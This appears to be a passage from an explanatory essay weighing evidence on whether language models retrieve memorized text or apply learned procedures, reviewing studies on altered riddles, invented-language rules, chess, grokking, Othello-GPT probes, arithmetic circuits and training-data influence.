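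### Is there anything like this for text?

No published theory seems to predict a language model's sentences the way Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts pictures. Large language models depend on attention, the component that makes the patchwork theory less accurate, and they usually generate text one token at a time instead of removing noise.

Some diffusion models are built for text and learn to fill in hidden tokens. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that such models at first get better at predicting new text, and later begin to copy their training text. The number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the amount of training text, so someone could measure it on a small collection and forecast it for a larger one. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found a related pattern in image models. They copied less as their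 training sets grew, and larger models needed larger sets before they stopped copying. Both results forecast when a model will copy, but not what it will produce when it doesn't.

For ordinary language models, the best advance predictions are about averages. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes "data mixing laws", formulas that relate a model's average prediction error to the proportions of web pages, books, code and other text in its training data. Researchers fit the formula to small models and use it to predict a larger model's error on a mixture nobody has tried. The survey also describes research on "mosaic memory", which found that models can memorize a passage by piecing together several overlapping near-copies of it. This finding concerns how models memorize existing passages, so it is not a theory that they write by patching text together.

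A patchwork theory of text would have to specify the pieces and the rule for joining them. Kamb and Ganguli specify both for pictures. Their pieces are patches of a stated size from a known set of pictures, and each pixel follows the patch that best matches its surroundings. Nguyen's pieces are runs of up to seven tokens, but he has no rule for choosing among his 378 ways of matching them. Bender and colleagues describe the stochastic parrot without giving the length of the pieces or the probabilities for joining them, so their description may be true but can't be used to work out the next word.

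### Merely recombination?

The claim that a system is merely recombining implies that nothing else needs explaining. Even if a recombination theory succeeds, testing that claim means examining what the theory fails to predict.

"Recombination" seems a fair description of what small convolutional networks do, since a formula made of training patches reproduces most of their output, including their errors. It is much less fair for the network with attention, because the formula misses what turns a patchwork into a recognizable object. A pixel-based score can hide how much this matters, because two pictures can agree on most of their pixels when only one of them looks like a horse.

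For text, agreement with a counting rule doesn't distinguish models from people. Liu and colleagues found that their index agreed with text from neural models about as often as with text written by humans. If high agreement showed that a writer was merely recombining, then the people who wrote the test documents were merely recombining too.

McCoy and colleagues' account of the cipher experiments has a different gap. It explains why GPT-4 writes "own" when the message says "owl", but a preference for probable English can't explain why GPT-4 ever writes "owl". It explains even less well how GPT-4 decoded 13 percent of the improbable strings of words and o1 decoded 47 percent, since almost any other sentence would have been more probable English. In terms of Bayes' theorem, those successes depend on the first factor, how well the answer fits the code, and the theory explains very little about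 how a model works that out. A human codebreaker with a smudged message should also weigh both factors, and would sometimes write "own" for the same reason.

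## Which experiments pit surface patterns against the right answer?

The sentence about the owl is a small experiment. The cipher requires "owl" where ordinary English favours "own", so the word a model writes is evidence about what its answer depended on. In a *conflict design* like this one, the researcher finds a question to which a familiar pattern gives one answer and a rule or instruction gives another, and writes down both answers before testing any model.

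Many tests of memorization measure how far a model's score falls when a familiar question is altered, but don't predict what the wrong answers will be. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code-writing models on 19 benchmarks, making gradually larger changes to each problem and recording the steepest drop in score. They reasoned that a model should fail abruptly on text it has memorized, but get worse gradually if it has learned the underlying principle. They accept that a steep drop could also happen because the model never learned enough about the subject to cope with the new version.

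The specific wrong answer a model gives can distinguish retrieval of a memorised answer from difficulty applying rules to a new version of a question. Suppose a model gets an altered question wrong. The probability of an error might be 0.9 if the model relies on retrieval and 0.4 if it follows rules but finds the new version hard. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.25 to 1 in favour of retrieval. Now suppose the model's answer is exactly the one that would have been right for the original question. The probability of that answer might be 0.8 under the retrieval account but only 0.05 under the rival account, because there are many other ways to be wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 16 to 1 in favour of retrieval.

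### Old tasks with new rules

Addition in base 9 is a simple example of a conflict between surface patterns and the right answer. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 10 comes right after 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 eleven familiar tasks and altered versions of each. The alterations included sums in unusual bases, a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model had understood the new rule, they also asked it an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. The models beat chance on most altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general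 skill but often also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

As with the disguised Blocks World problems, part of the drop may occur only because the new version is harder. It would also be harder for a bookkeeper used to base 10. If she kept writing 89, the base-10 answer, that would be better evidence of habit than her total number of mistakes.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study cited in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, found that language models' high scores on a set of school math word problems can fall when researchers alter the problems in controlled ways.

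Newer models do much better on some of these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many planning problems with randomized names as with ordinary ones. But when Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 exam questions for six models, average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent on versions that described things indirectly instead of naming them. This is weak evidence, though. GPT-4o showed no drop, but it had written the new versions itself, which may have helped it. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2 percent of the original questions right, which is so low for that model that something probably went wrong with the test.

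### Riddles without the trick

In an old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. The solution is that they are only three people, because the group is a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the number of fish to four. The obvious reading, that there are four people, now works, and the old solution would leave one fish over.

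The experiment used 30 pairs like this. The alteration makes each question easier for anyone who reads it carefully, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to extra difficulty, although in base 9 it might be. Nine models answered every question ten times, each time giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, and none used an extended reasoning mode. A hundred adults at Princeton answered six questions each.

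| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models made the predicted mistake of answering as if there were a trick. These mistakes made up about 45 percent of all their answers to those riddles.

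Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original but the less likely to solve the altered version. A model that was simply bad at riddles would have done worse on both, so this is good evidence that memories of the original riddles interfered with answers to the altered ones.

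Memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead to the mistake, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini solved far more of the altered versions. The amount of memorized text therefore can't explain the difference.

Some of the altered questions are also odd. "How is that possible?" suggests that something needs explaining, so a listener might reasonably look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that questions worded like riddles nearly always have tricks in the training data, so it is sensible to expect one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed one. Their reply seems right for the fish question, which the old solution contradicts. It is less convincing for questions with several defensible answers, although sensible alternatives count as correct in the scores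 above.

The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorized. A fairer experiment would teach people the original riddles, wait a week, and then give them the altered ones. The mistakes people make about Moses and the ark suggest that some would get the altered riddles wrong.

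### Rules for an invented language

If memory can override the wording of a question, an instruction might also override familiar patterns of language. Zimmerman and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by asking models to write in invented languages. The prompts gave rules but no examples of the output. The five systems tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with intermediate reasoning, and Qwen without it. Each produced 50 outputs for every rule.

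One set of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one version, the prompt listed these pairs, but the model had to write an ordinary English story. In another, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the model had to write a story in that language. If models merely repeat text from the prompt, the pairs should appear about equally often in both stories. They made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57 percent in its typical new-language story.

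In another set, models had to add an irrelevant second verb next to each main verb. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings, so picking a related verb would follow the familiar pattern. When the instructions explicitly required the extra verb to be unrelated, every model produced verbs further in meaning from the main verbs.

The clearest conflict between surface patterns and the right answer comes from a translation task. In the first language, the ending -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copies -qw from a past-tense verb therefore puts the translation in the future. The task has about 15 such constraints, and Qwen with reasoning occasionally satisfied all of them.

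Zimmerman and colleagues also worked out what simple counting would predict. For 12 versions of the translation prompts, they used Liu and colleagues' searchable index to find the most likely next token in several training corpora. That token belonged to the right answer for only one version.

The statistical comparison for the translations is weaker. It shows that the models' outputs were closer to the right answer than random characters were, but the same might be true of a model that copied every ending and got every tense wrong. That model's output would be a better control. The exact matches don't have this problem, because such a model would never produce them.

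Zimmerman and colleagues say their results count against the strong parrot hypothesis "even for base-model LLMs", but their evidence on base models is thin. Llama was the only base model they tested, and it used the rare letter pairs about as rarely when told to write in them as when it had only seen them. It also had no measurable success on a harder translation task, where the output is mainly digits and punctuation. On that task, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and the next best model, GPT-4o, had 0.06.

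### Unfamiliar chess positions

Public records of chess games give a rough idea of which positions a model has seen often in training. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses 500 positions at each of three distances from recorded play. The closest are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the middle group, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the most distant group, it put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

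The models made more illegal moves in strange positions than in ordinary ones. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them shouldn't show this difference.

| Share of illegal moves | Known openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

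Other companies' models showed the same trend at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 0.2 percent in openings to 51.6 percent with randomly placed pieces. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 2.2 to 72.0 percent, or to 54.3 percent excluding replies that hit a length limit.

This design has no built-in conflict, because it doesn't predict which illegal move a retrieving model would choose. The random positions were also less familiar than the openings and far more likely to have the player to move in check (54 percent, compared with 0.4 percent). Most moves are illegal for a player in check, who has to get out of it immediately. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 percent of the random positions with check but in only 0.9 percent of those without. Familiarity probably mattered more for the other models, since their illegal-move rates rose with distance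 even when the player wasn't in check. GPT-4o's rose from 32.7 percent in the middle group to 51.7 percent in the random positions.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because each thousand tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's losses by 22.5 percent in known openings and by only 3.8 percent in random positions. But GPT-5 also wrote about five times as many tokens for the random positions, as a careful person would on harder problems, and its illegal moves fell from 65 to 12.4 percent. That looks more like working through the rules and applying them than like memorization.

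They also had no human players to compare with. They argue that people would get slower in odd positions without breaking more rules, and cite an experiment in which players looked for checks on boards with unfamiliar symbols. The players took longer, but their error rate stayed below 1 percent. This makes the argument plausible, though spotting a check is easier than choosing a legal move.

A researcher could set the familiar pattern against the right answer by taking a famous chess opening and shifting one piece so that the usual reply becomes illegal. Models that retrieve the usual reply should play it anyway.

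### More combinations than anyone has written

A researcher can also try to make sure that no stored answer exists. For *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They picked a topic and k skills at random and asked a model for a very short text on the topic that showed all the skills.

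In one example with four skills, GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist. He compares the certainty of his victory to that of an object falling (metaphor and everyday physics), infers that he is nimble because most renowned duellists are (statistical syllogism), and says that only uneven ground could make him lose (self-serving bias). The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to complete a four-skill task themselves.

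The number of ways to choose k skills from N is

N! ÷ (k! (N − k)!).

With 1,000 skills, there are more than 10¹⁰ ways to choose four and more than 10¹² ways to choose five. With the 101 skills used in the experiment, there are about 79 million ways to choose five, and pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives about 8 billion tasks.

Having 8 billion possible tasks doesn't by itself rule out that the training text covered them all, since ten trillion tokens would contain 200 billion passages of fifty tokens. But full coverage is unlikely, because few passages are about a topic like duelling, and very few of those show five particular skills at once. Yu and colleagues used estimates of how common the skills and topics are to calculate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills used a combination absent from the training data. With six skills, they estimated that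 most did.

They say GPT-4 went beyond the behaviour of a stochastic parrot, by which they mean that it correctly used combinations of skills and topics it hadn't seen. But Bender and colleagues described the parrot as stitching together pieces it had seen, which also produces new combinations. Their account has more trouble explaining why the result makes sense. If a model has to show three skills in at most two sentences, for instance, at least one sentence has to show two skills, so the model can't just place three stock sentences side by side. A rule for joining pieces that reliably produced sensible combinations would also be hard to distinguish from using the skills.

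GPT-4 and Llama 2 marked the answers, and people spot-checked the marking. Judging whether two sentences contain a red herring is also less certain than judging whether a chess move is legal.

### People make some of the same mistakes

Critics often treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as a sign that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether people are sensitive to such details too. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. The painting is still north of him, and the answer should be the same if the object is the city of Chicago.

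People correctly answered 58 percent of the compass questions about nearby objects and 64 percent of those about distant places, compared with 71 percent of all questions. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, averaged 61 percent and did poorly on much the same kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. When the researchers retested a second group of people on the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness can't explain all the errors.

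Some of the mistakes may be sensible readings of an odd story. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 percent of people say that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee is replaced with stew, fewer than 1 percent say that the stew gets colder. Most readers probably assume that the stove is in the story for a reason and that Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan asked for the most likely ending and accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. Mistakes on the compass questions are harder to explain this way.

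They also looked inside Gemma for the source of the resemblance. Some attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a text, responded mainly to details such as "painting", while others responded mainly to relations such as "north of". Switching off the detail heads reduced the resemblance between Gemma's answers and people's much more than switching off the relation heads. So the model represented the relations, but its humanlike pattern of answers depended more on the details.

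These results weaken the common argument that such mistakes show a system can't reason. If people can reason and still make them, then the mistakes are fairly probable whether or not a system can reason, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The test measures how much an answer depends on irrelevant content under the test's conditions, not what the same person or model could do with more effort. Someone who says the painting is now to the south can usually see the mistake when asked to think again, and GPT-5 made far fewer illegal chess moves with more reasoning.

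On some tests, though, people and models err differently. People looked for a trick in 11.6 percent of the altered riddles, and models did so in 49.7 percent. An inflationist can cite human errors to dismiss a model's failure only if the errors are similar in kind and frequency and the people have comparable experience with the material.

Some of the strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study made fewer of the mistakes that people make. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87 percent. The researchers had predicted that a pattern matcher would be sensitive to content, so this should count as some evidence against pattern matching in these two models. But they suggest that the best models have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, and that this needn't mean their representations are more abstract. They admit they couldn't inspect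 these models' mechanisms. Their suggestion may be right, but if pattern matching can explain both the mistakes and their disappearance, the test can't falsify it.

### Which patterns count?

Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, granting that anyone who allows patterns "at any level of abstraction" can describe essentially all their results as pattern matching. They see no sharp boundary between surface patterns and abstract ones, and they claim to have refuted only explanations based on surface patterns. They also say their results don't demonstrate reasoning.

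Another altered riddle shows why the level matters. In the original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

| Pattern that a model might match | Answer to the altered riddle |
|---|---|
| The wording of this riddle | The horse is called Friday |
| Questions that sound like riddles | A trick of some kind |
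| Questions about counting days | Monday is three days after Friday |

The last pattern gives the same answer as reasoning would, so this riddle can't distinguish between them, but a version that put them in conflict could. If the question added that the town had abolished Saturdays, the usual count would still give Monday, but the right answer would be Tuesday. A model that answered "Tuesday" might still be matching a more abstract pattern, such as "apply the stated change to the calendar". Each time a deflationist appeals to a more abstract pattern, she gives up a prediction that models will fail, so she has to name in advance the most abstract pattern she thinks they can match.

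The studies therefore bear on quite different claims.

| Study | Claim it counts against | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The models of 2023 had no skill beyond the usual version of a task | Those models did better under familiar rules |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Models always repeat a memorized solution | Without extended reasoning, most models often look for a trick because a question resembles a known riddle |
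| *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* | Surface statistics explain everything a model writes | Some models can follow new rules that oppose familiar patterns |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Models apply the rules of chess equally reliably in every position | Performance falls in unfamiliar positions, partly for other reasons |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4 only reused combinations it had seen | GPT-4 could combine familiar skills in new ways |
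| Studdiford and Lupyan | Only systems that can't reason are sensitive to irrelevant content | People and many models rely on content in everyday judgements |

The invented languages also suggest a more modest, testable deflationary claim. Most models scored lower on writing a story in rare letter pairs than on the double-verb tasks, although the story had only one main rule. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models struggle when they can't express familiar functions in familiar word forms. If so, unfamiliar output should cause more trouble than additional rules. The existing ranking can't confirm this, because the researchers scored the tasks differently and compared only five systems. Researchers could test the claim better by varying the number of rules and the strangeness of the output separately, scoring every task the same way, and predicting the order of difficulty beforehand.

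## Can a model's internals or its training data settle whether it retrieves?

Behavioural tests, such as the altered riddles, can only separate accounts that predict different answers. For example, one program could multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12 by looking up each product in a table of 144 entries, and another could use repeated addition. Both would give the same 144 answers, so nobody could use those answers to tell which program was which.

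A programmer who can inspect the code of both programs has more evidence about how they work. If she changes the table's entry for 7 × 8, only that one of the 144 answers goes wrong. If she changes the adding step in the other program, many answers go wrong, in a pattern she could predict. The difference also matters to users, because the table has no entry for 13 × 17.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) treats the dispute about language models as a question of whether memorization and "stochastic table look-up" drive everything a model does, or whether internal representations of the sort found in animal cognition drive some of it. A complete table of the training text wouldn't fit into a model much smaller than that text, but partial tables would. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity or its training text to find out what it uses.

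### A clock with 113 hours

The clearest known case of a network replacing memorized answers with a procedure involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

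The network soon got all the training pairs right but most of the other pairs wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds a and b:

1. It converts each number into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. Here w = 2πk ÷ 113, and k is a whole number that sets how often the numbers wrap around the circle.
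2. It combines the two positions using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines. The result is the position of the sum.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

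A single wave would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. If the network's five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

This description accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the scores the network gave to possible answers. The researchers also tested it by removing each of the five waves from the output, and the network's errors became clearly larger each time. When they kept the five waves and removed everything else, the errors became smaller, which is hard to explain if the network was still relying on a table.

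They could also follow the procedure as it developed.

| Passes through the training pairs | Training pairs | Other pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Soon right | Mostly wrong | Memorized answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Right | Mostly wrong | The wave calculation builds up beside them |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Right | Rapidly become right | Training removes the memorized answers |

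The wave calculation replaced the table of memorized answers because the researchers trained the networks with *weight decay*, which continually shrinks a network's weights. The calculation works with smaller weights than the table does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalized.

Anyone who had tested the network's answers after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorized, but it had already learned most of a general procedure. So failure on new cases is weaker evidence of pure retrieval than it seems. The experiment also refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict the right token can do nothing but store and look up answers. It is much less informative about large language models, which learn many tasks at once and rarely see the same text thousands of times.

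Later studies give mixed evidence on how far the finding extends. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of wave calculation in a network with a quite different design, and confirms by intervention that the network depends on it. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. A procedure found in one network therefore may not be used in another.

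### A board that nobody described

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them all. But it might have learned only which moves tend to follow which, without tracking where the discs were.

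To look for such a record, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, separate small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Their probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, and were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

That alone doesn't show that the network tracks the board. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the network's activity might only preserve the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello and computes the position from those moves. The network might also carry information about the board without using it.

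Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such risks to a well-known false positive in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues note that probing and several other methods have produced equally plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

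To answer this worry, Li and colleagues first trained probes on an untrained copy of the network. These probes were wrong about a quarter of the time, so most of the information came from training. They also edited the activity that the probes read, changing a black disc to white, and the moves Othello-GPT predicted changed to suit the edited board. If the network did not use its record of the board, the edit should not have changed its predictions in this way.

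In another experiment they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained the network on the rest. On games with the missing opening, it still made illegal moves only about 0.02 percent of the time. Some positions from the removed games can also arise from other openings, so the researchers hadn't withheld all of them, but a network that only stored move sequences should still have done much worse.

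Yetman says that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting that information. An accurate probe shows only that the first condition is met, and the edits are evidence for the others.

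Othello-GPT therefore counts against the strong claim that a system trained only on sequences can't keep track of the situation they describe. But a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, whereas ordinary text describes the world partially and often wrongly. The edits also don't show how the network updates its board. It might apply general rules of Othello, or hundreds of narrow rules that happen to cover most positions.

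### Arithmetic from narrow rules

In large language models, researchers have found something closer to a collection of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with a large effect formed the model's arithmetic *circuit*. When the researchers replaced all activity outside the circuit in Llama 3 8B with its average, the circuit preserved 96 percent of performance on their measure.

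Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern and raised the probability of answers that fitted it. One, for instance, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

Such neurons can together produce an exact answer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model is given 226 − 68. One neuron raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, a second those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only the correct answer, 158, gets support from all three, although no single neuron stores that answer or does the subtraction.

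Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. Both sides can find support in this. The researchers describe the neurons as *key-value memories*, in which the key is a pattern in the question and the value is the set of answers the neuron makes more likely. This is very close to what deflationists mean by approximate retrieval. The researchers found no sign of the column-by-column method that children learn, and about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

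However, there are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers if the total is at most 1,000. The researchers analyzed 3,200 neurons per operation, far too few to give each sum its own neuron. The rules must therefore combine to answer many sums that no single neuron stores.

The neuron classification is also somewhat loose. The researchers devised the categories after looking at the neurons' activity and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60 percent, which let them classify 91 percent of the neurons. Categories devised afterwards can fit almost anything, so a further test matters more. The researchers disabled the neurons for one kind of rule and compared the model's accuracy on problems where the rule applied and problems where it didn't. They used only problems that the models had originally solved, so a useful next step would be to forecast the models' mistakes, which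 should be most common on problems where few rules favour the right answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced many of its neurons with components called features, which are easier to interpret, traced how the features influenced one another, and tested their conclusions on the original model. Their account of addition includes "lookup table" features, one of which responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Other features roughly estimate the sum. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

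The model's addition is partly retrieval, since it has memorized that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the same memorized fact applies to both 36 + 59 and 1,246 + 3,079, just as one entry in a child's table of single-digit sums applies to many larger sums.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. They found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which there would be no reason to expect if it were relying on a memorized sentence about Dallas.

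The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps. Each step may itself be retrieval of a fact, so a deflationist can accept the whole analysis and say that the model made two retrievals. But she can't say that the model only found a similar sentence for this prompt. How often Haiku takes such steps is unknown. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

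### Tracing an answer to its documents

Evidence from training data can also distinguish the accounts. If a model retrieves an answer, documents containing that answer should have strongly influenced its output, and different questions should depend on different documents. If it has learned a procedure, the same documents should influence its output on many questions of one type, whatever their answers.

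Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from the training data. For each document, they estimated how the probability of the model's answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. Some questions were factual, and others required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

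| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | Mathematical questions with the answer there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For factual questions, the models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each question. For mathematical questions of the same type, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents showed how to do the calculation, for example with a formula or code.

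Deflationists who expected models to find stored answers were right about many of the factual questions but wrong about most of the mathematical ones. Those who expected models to draw on stored methods were largely right about both. The study therefore supports the claim that "the method was in the training data", and its measure of influence could have refuted that claim.

This result calls for caution for three reasons. First, the sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so documents with the mathematical answers may lie outside it. Documents with the factual answers could have been missed in the same way, though, and those answers turned up often. Second, the estimates of influence are approximations, because retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical. Third, calculating a slope is easy, so the result may not carry over to problems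 that need many steps.

Few outsiders could repeat the experiment on a leading commercial model, because they would need its weights and its training text, and companies seldom release both. A deflationist and her critic may therefore agree on which measurement would settle their argument but be unable to make it.

### Memorization in bits

Gan and colleagues describe one proposed measure of memorization, the *adversarial compression ratio*, which counts a training passage as memorized if a prompt much shorter than the passage can make the model produce it. This works well for a page of a novel but badly for the multiples of 7 up to 7,000, because a model that can add could produce that list from a short prompt without having memorized it.

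*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by subtracting what a general knowledge of the material would predict anyway. Let H(X) be the number of bits needed to record the training data X. The bits that a trained model saves are

H(X) − H(X given the model).

Some of these savings come from regularities in the data, such as grammar or arithmetic, that would also help with new text. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a reference, ideally the true process that generated the data and in practice a stronger model. *Unintended memorization* is what the trained model saves beyond the reference:

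H(X given the reference) − H(X given the reference and the model).

They count the rest as generalization. For instance, if a sentence takes 40 bits to record using the reference alone, and 10 bits using both the reference and the trained model, the model has memorized 30 bits of it. The list of multiples would take very few bits with a reference that can add, so there would be almost nothing left to memorize.

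Researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on random sequences to find out how much a model can memorize. These sequences contain no regularities, so anything a model learned about them had to be memorized. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorized until they had nearly reached that capacity. With more text, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize.

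If the same rate holds for much larger models, the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier storage example can memorize about 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or about 2 percent of its compressed training text. This is much lower than the limit set by its file size. It is an extrapolation, because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion weights.

Deflationists can use the definition to make a claim that could be wrong, such as that more than half of what a model saves on some collection of text is unintended memorization. But the result depends on the reference model. If the reference model can also recite the Lord's Prayer, reciting it doesn't count as unintended memorization, though most people would call it a clear case of retrieval. Conversely, if someone measured the network that adds modulo 113 against a reference model that can't do such sums, the network's success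 on its training pairs would count as memorization, even after it had learned the general procedure.

The measure also describes how much text a model has memorized rather than how it produced a particular answer. A model that has memorized 2 percent of its training text may or may not have used that 2 percent to answer a particular question. Only evidence about that answer, such as an intervention or a trace of the documents that influenced it, can show whether it did.

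### How much more internals can reveal

Two leading research teams no longer make a complete account of a network their main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can understand. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives priority to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift partly to the needs of current safety work, such as investigating why models misbehave and catching problems that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team, which included Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular addition network, described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

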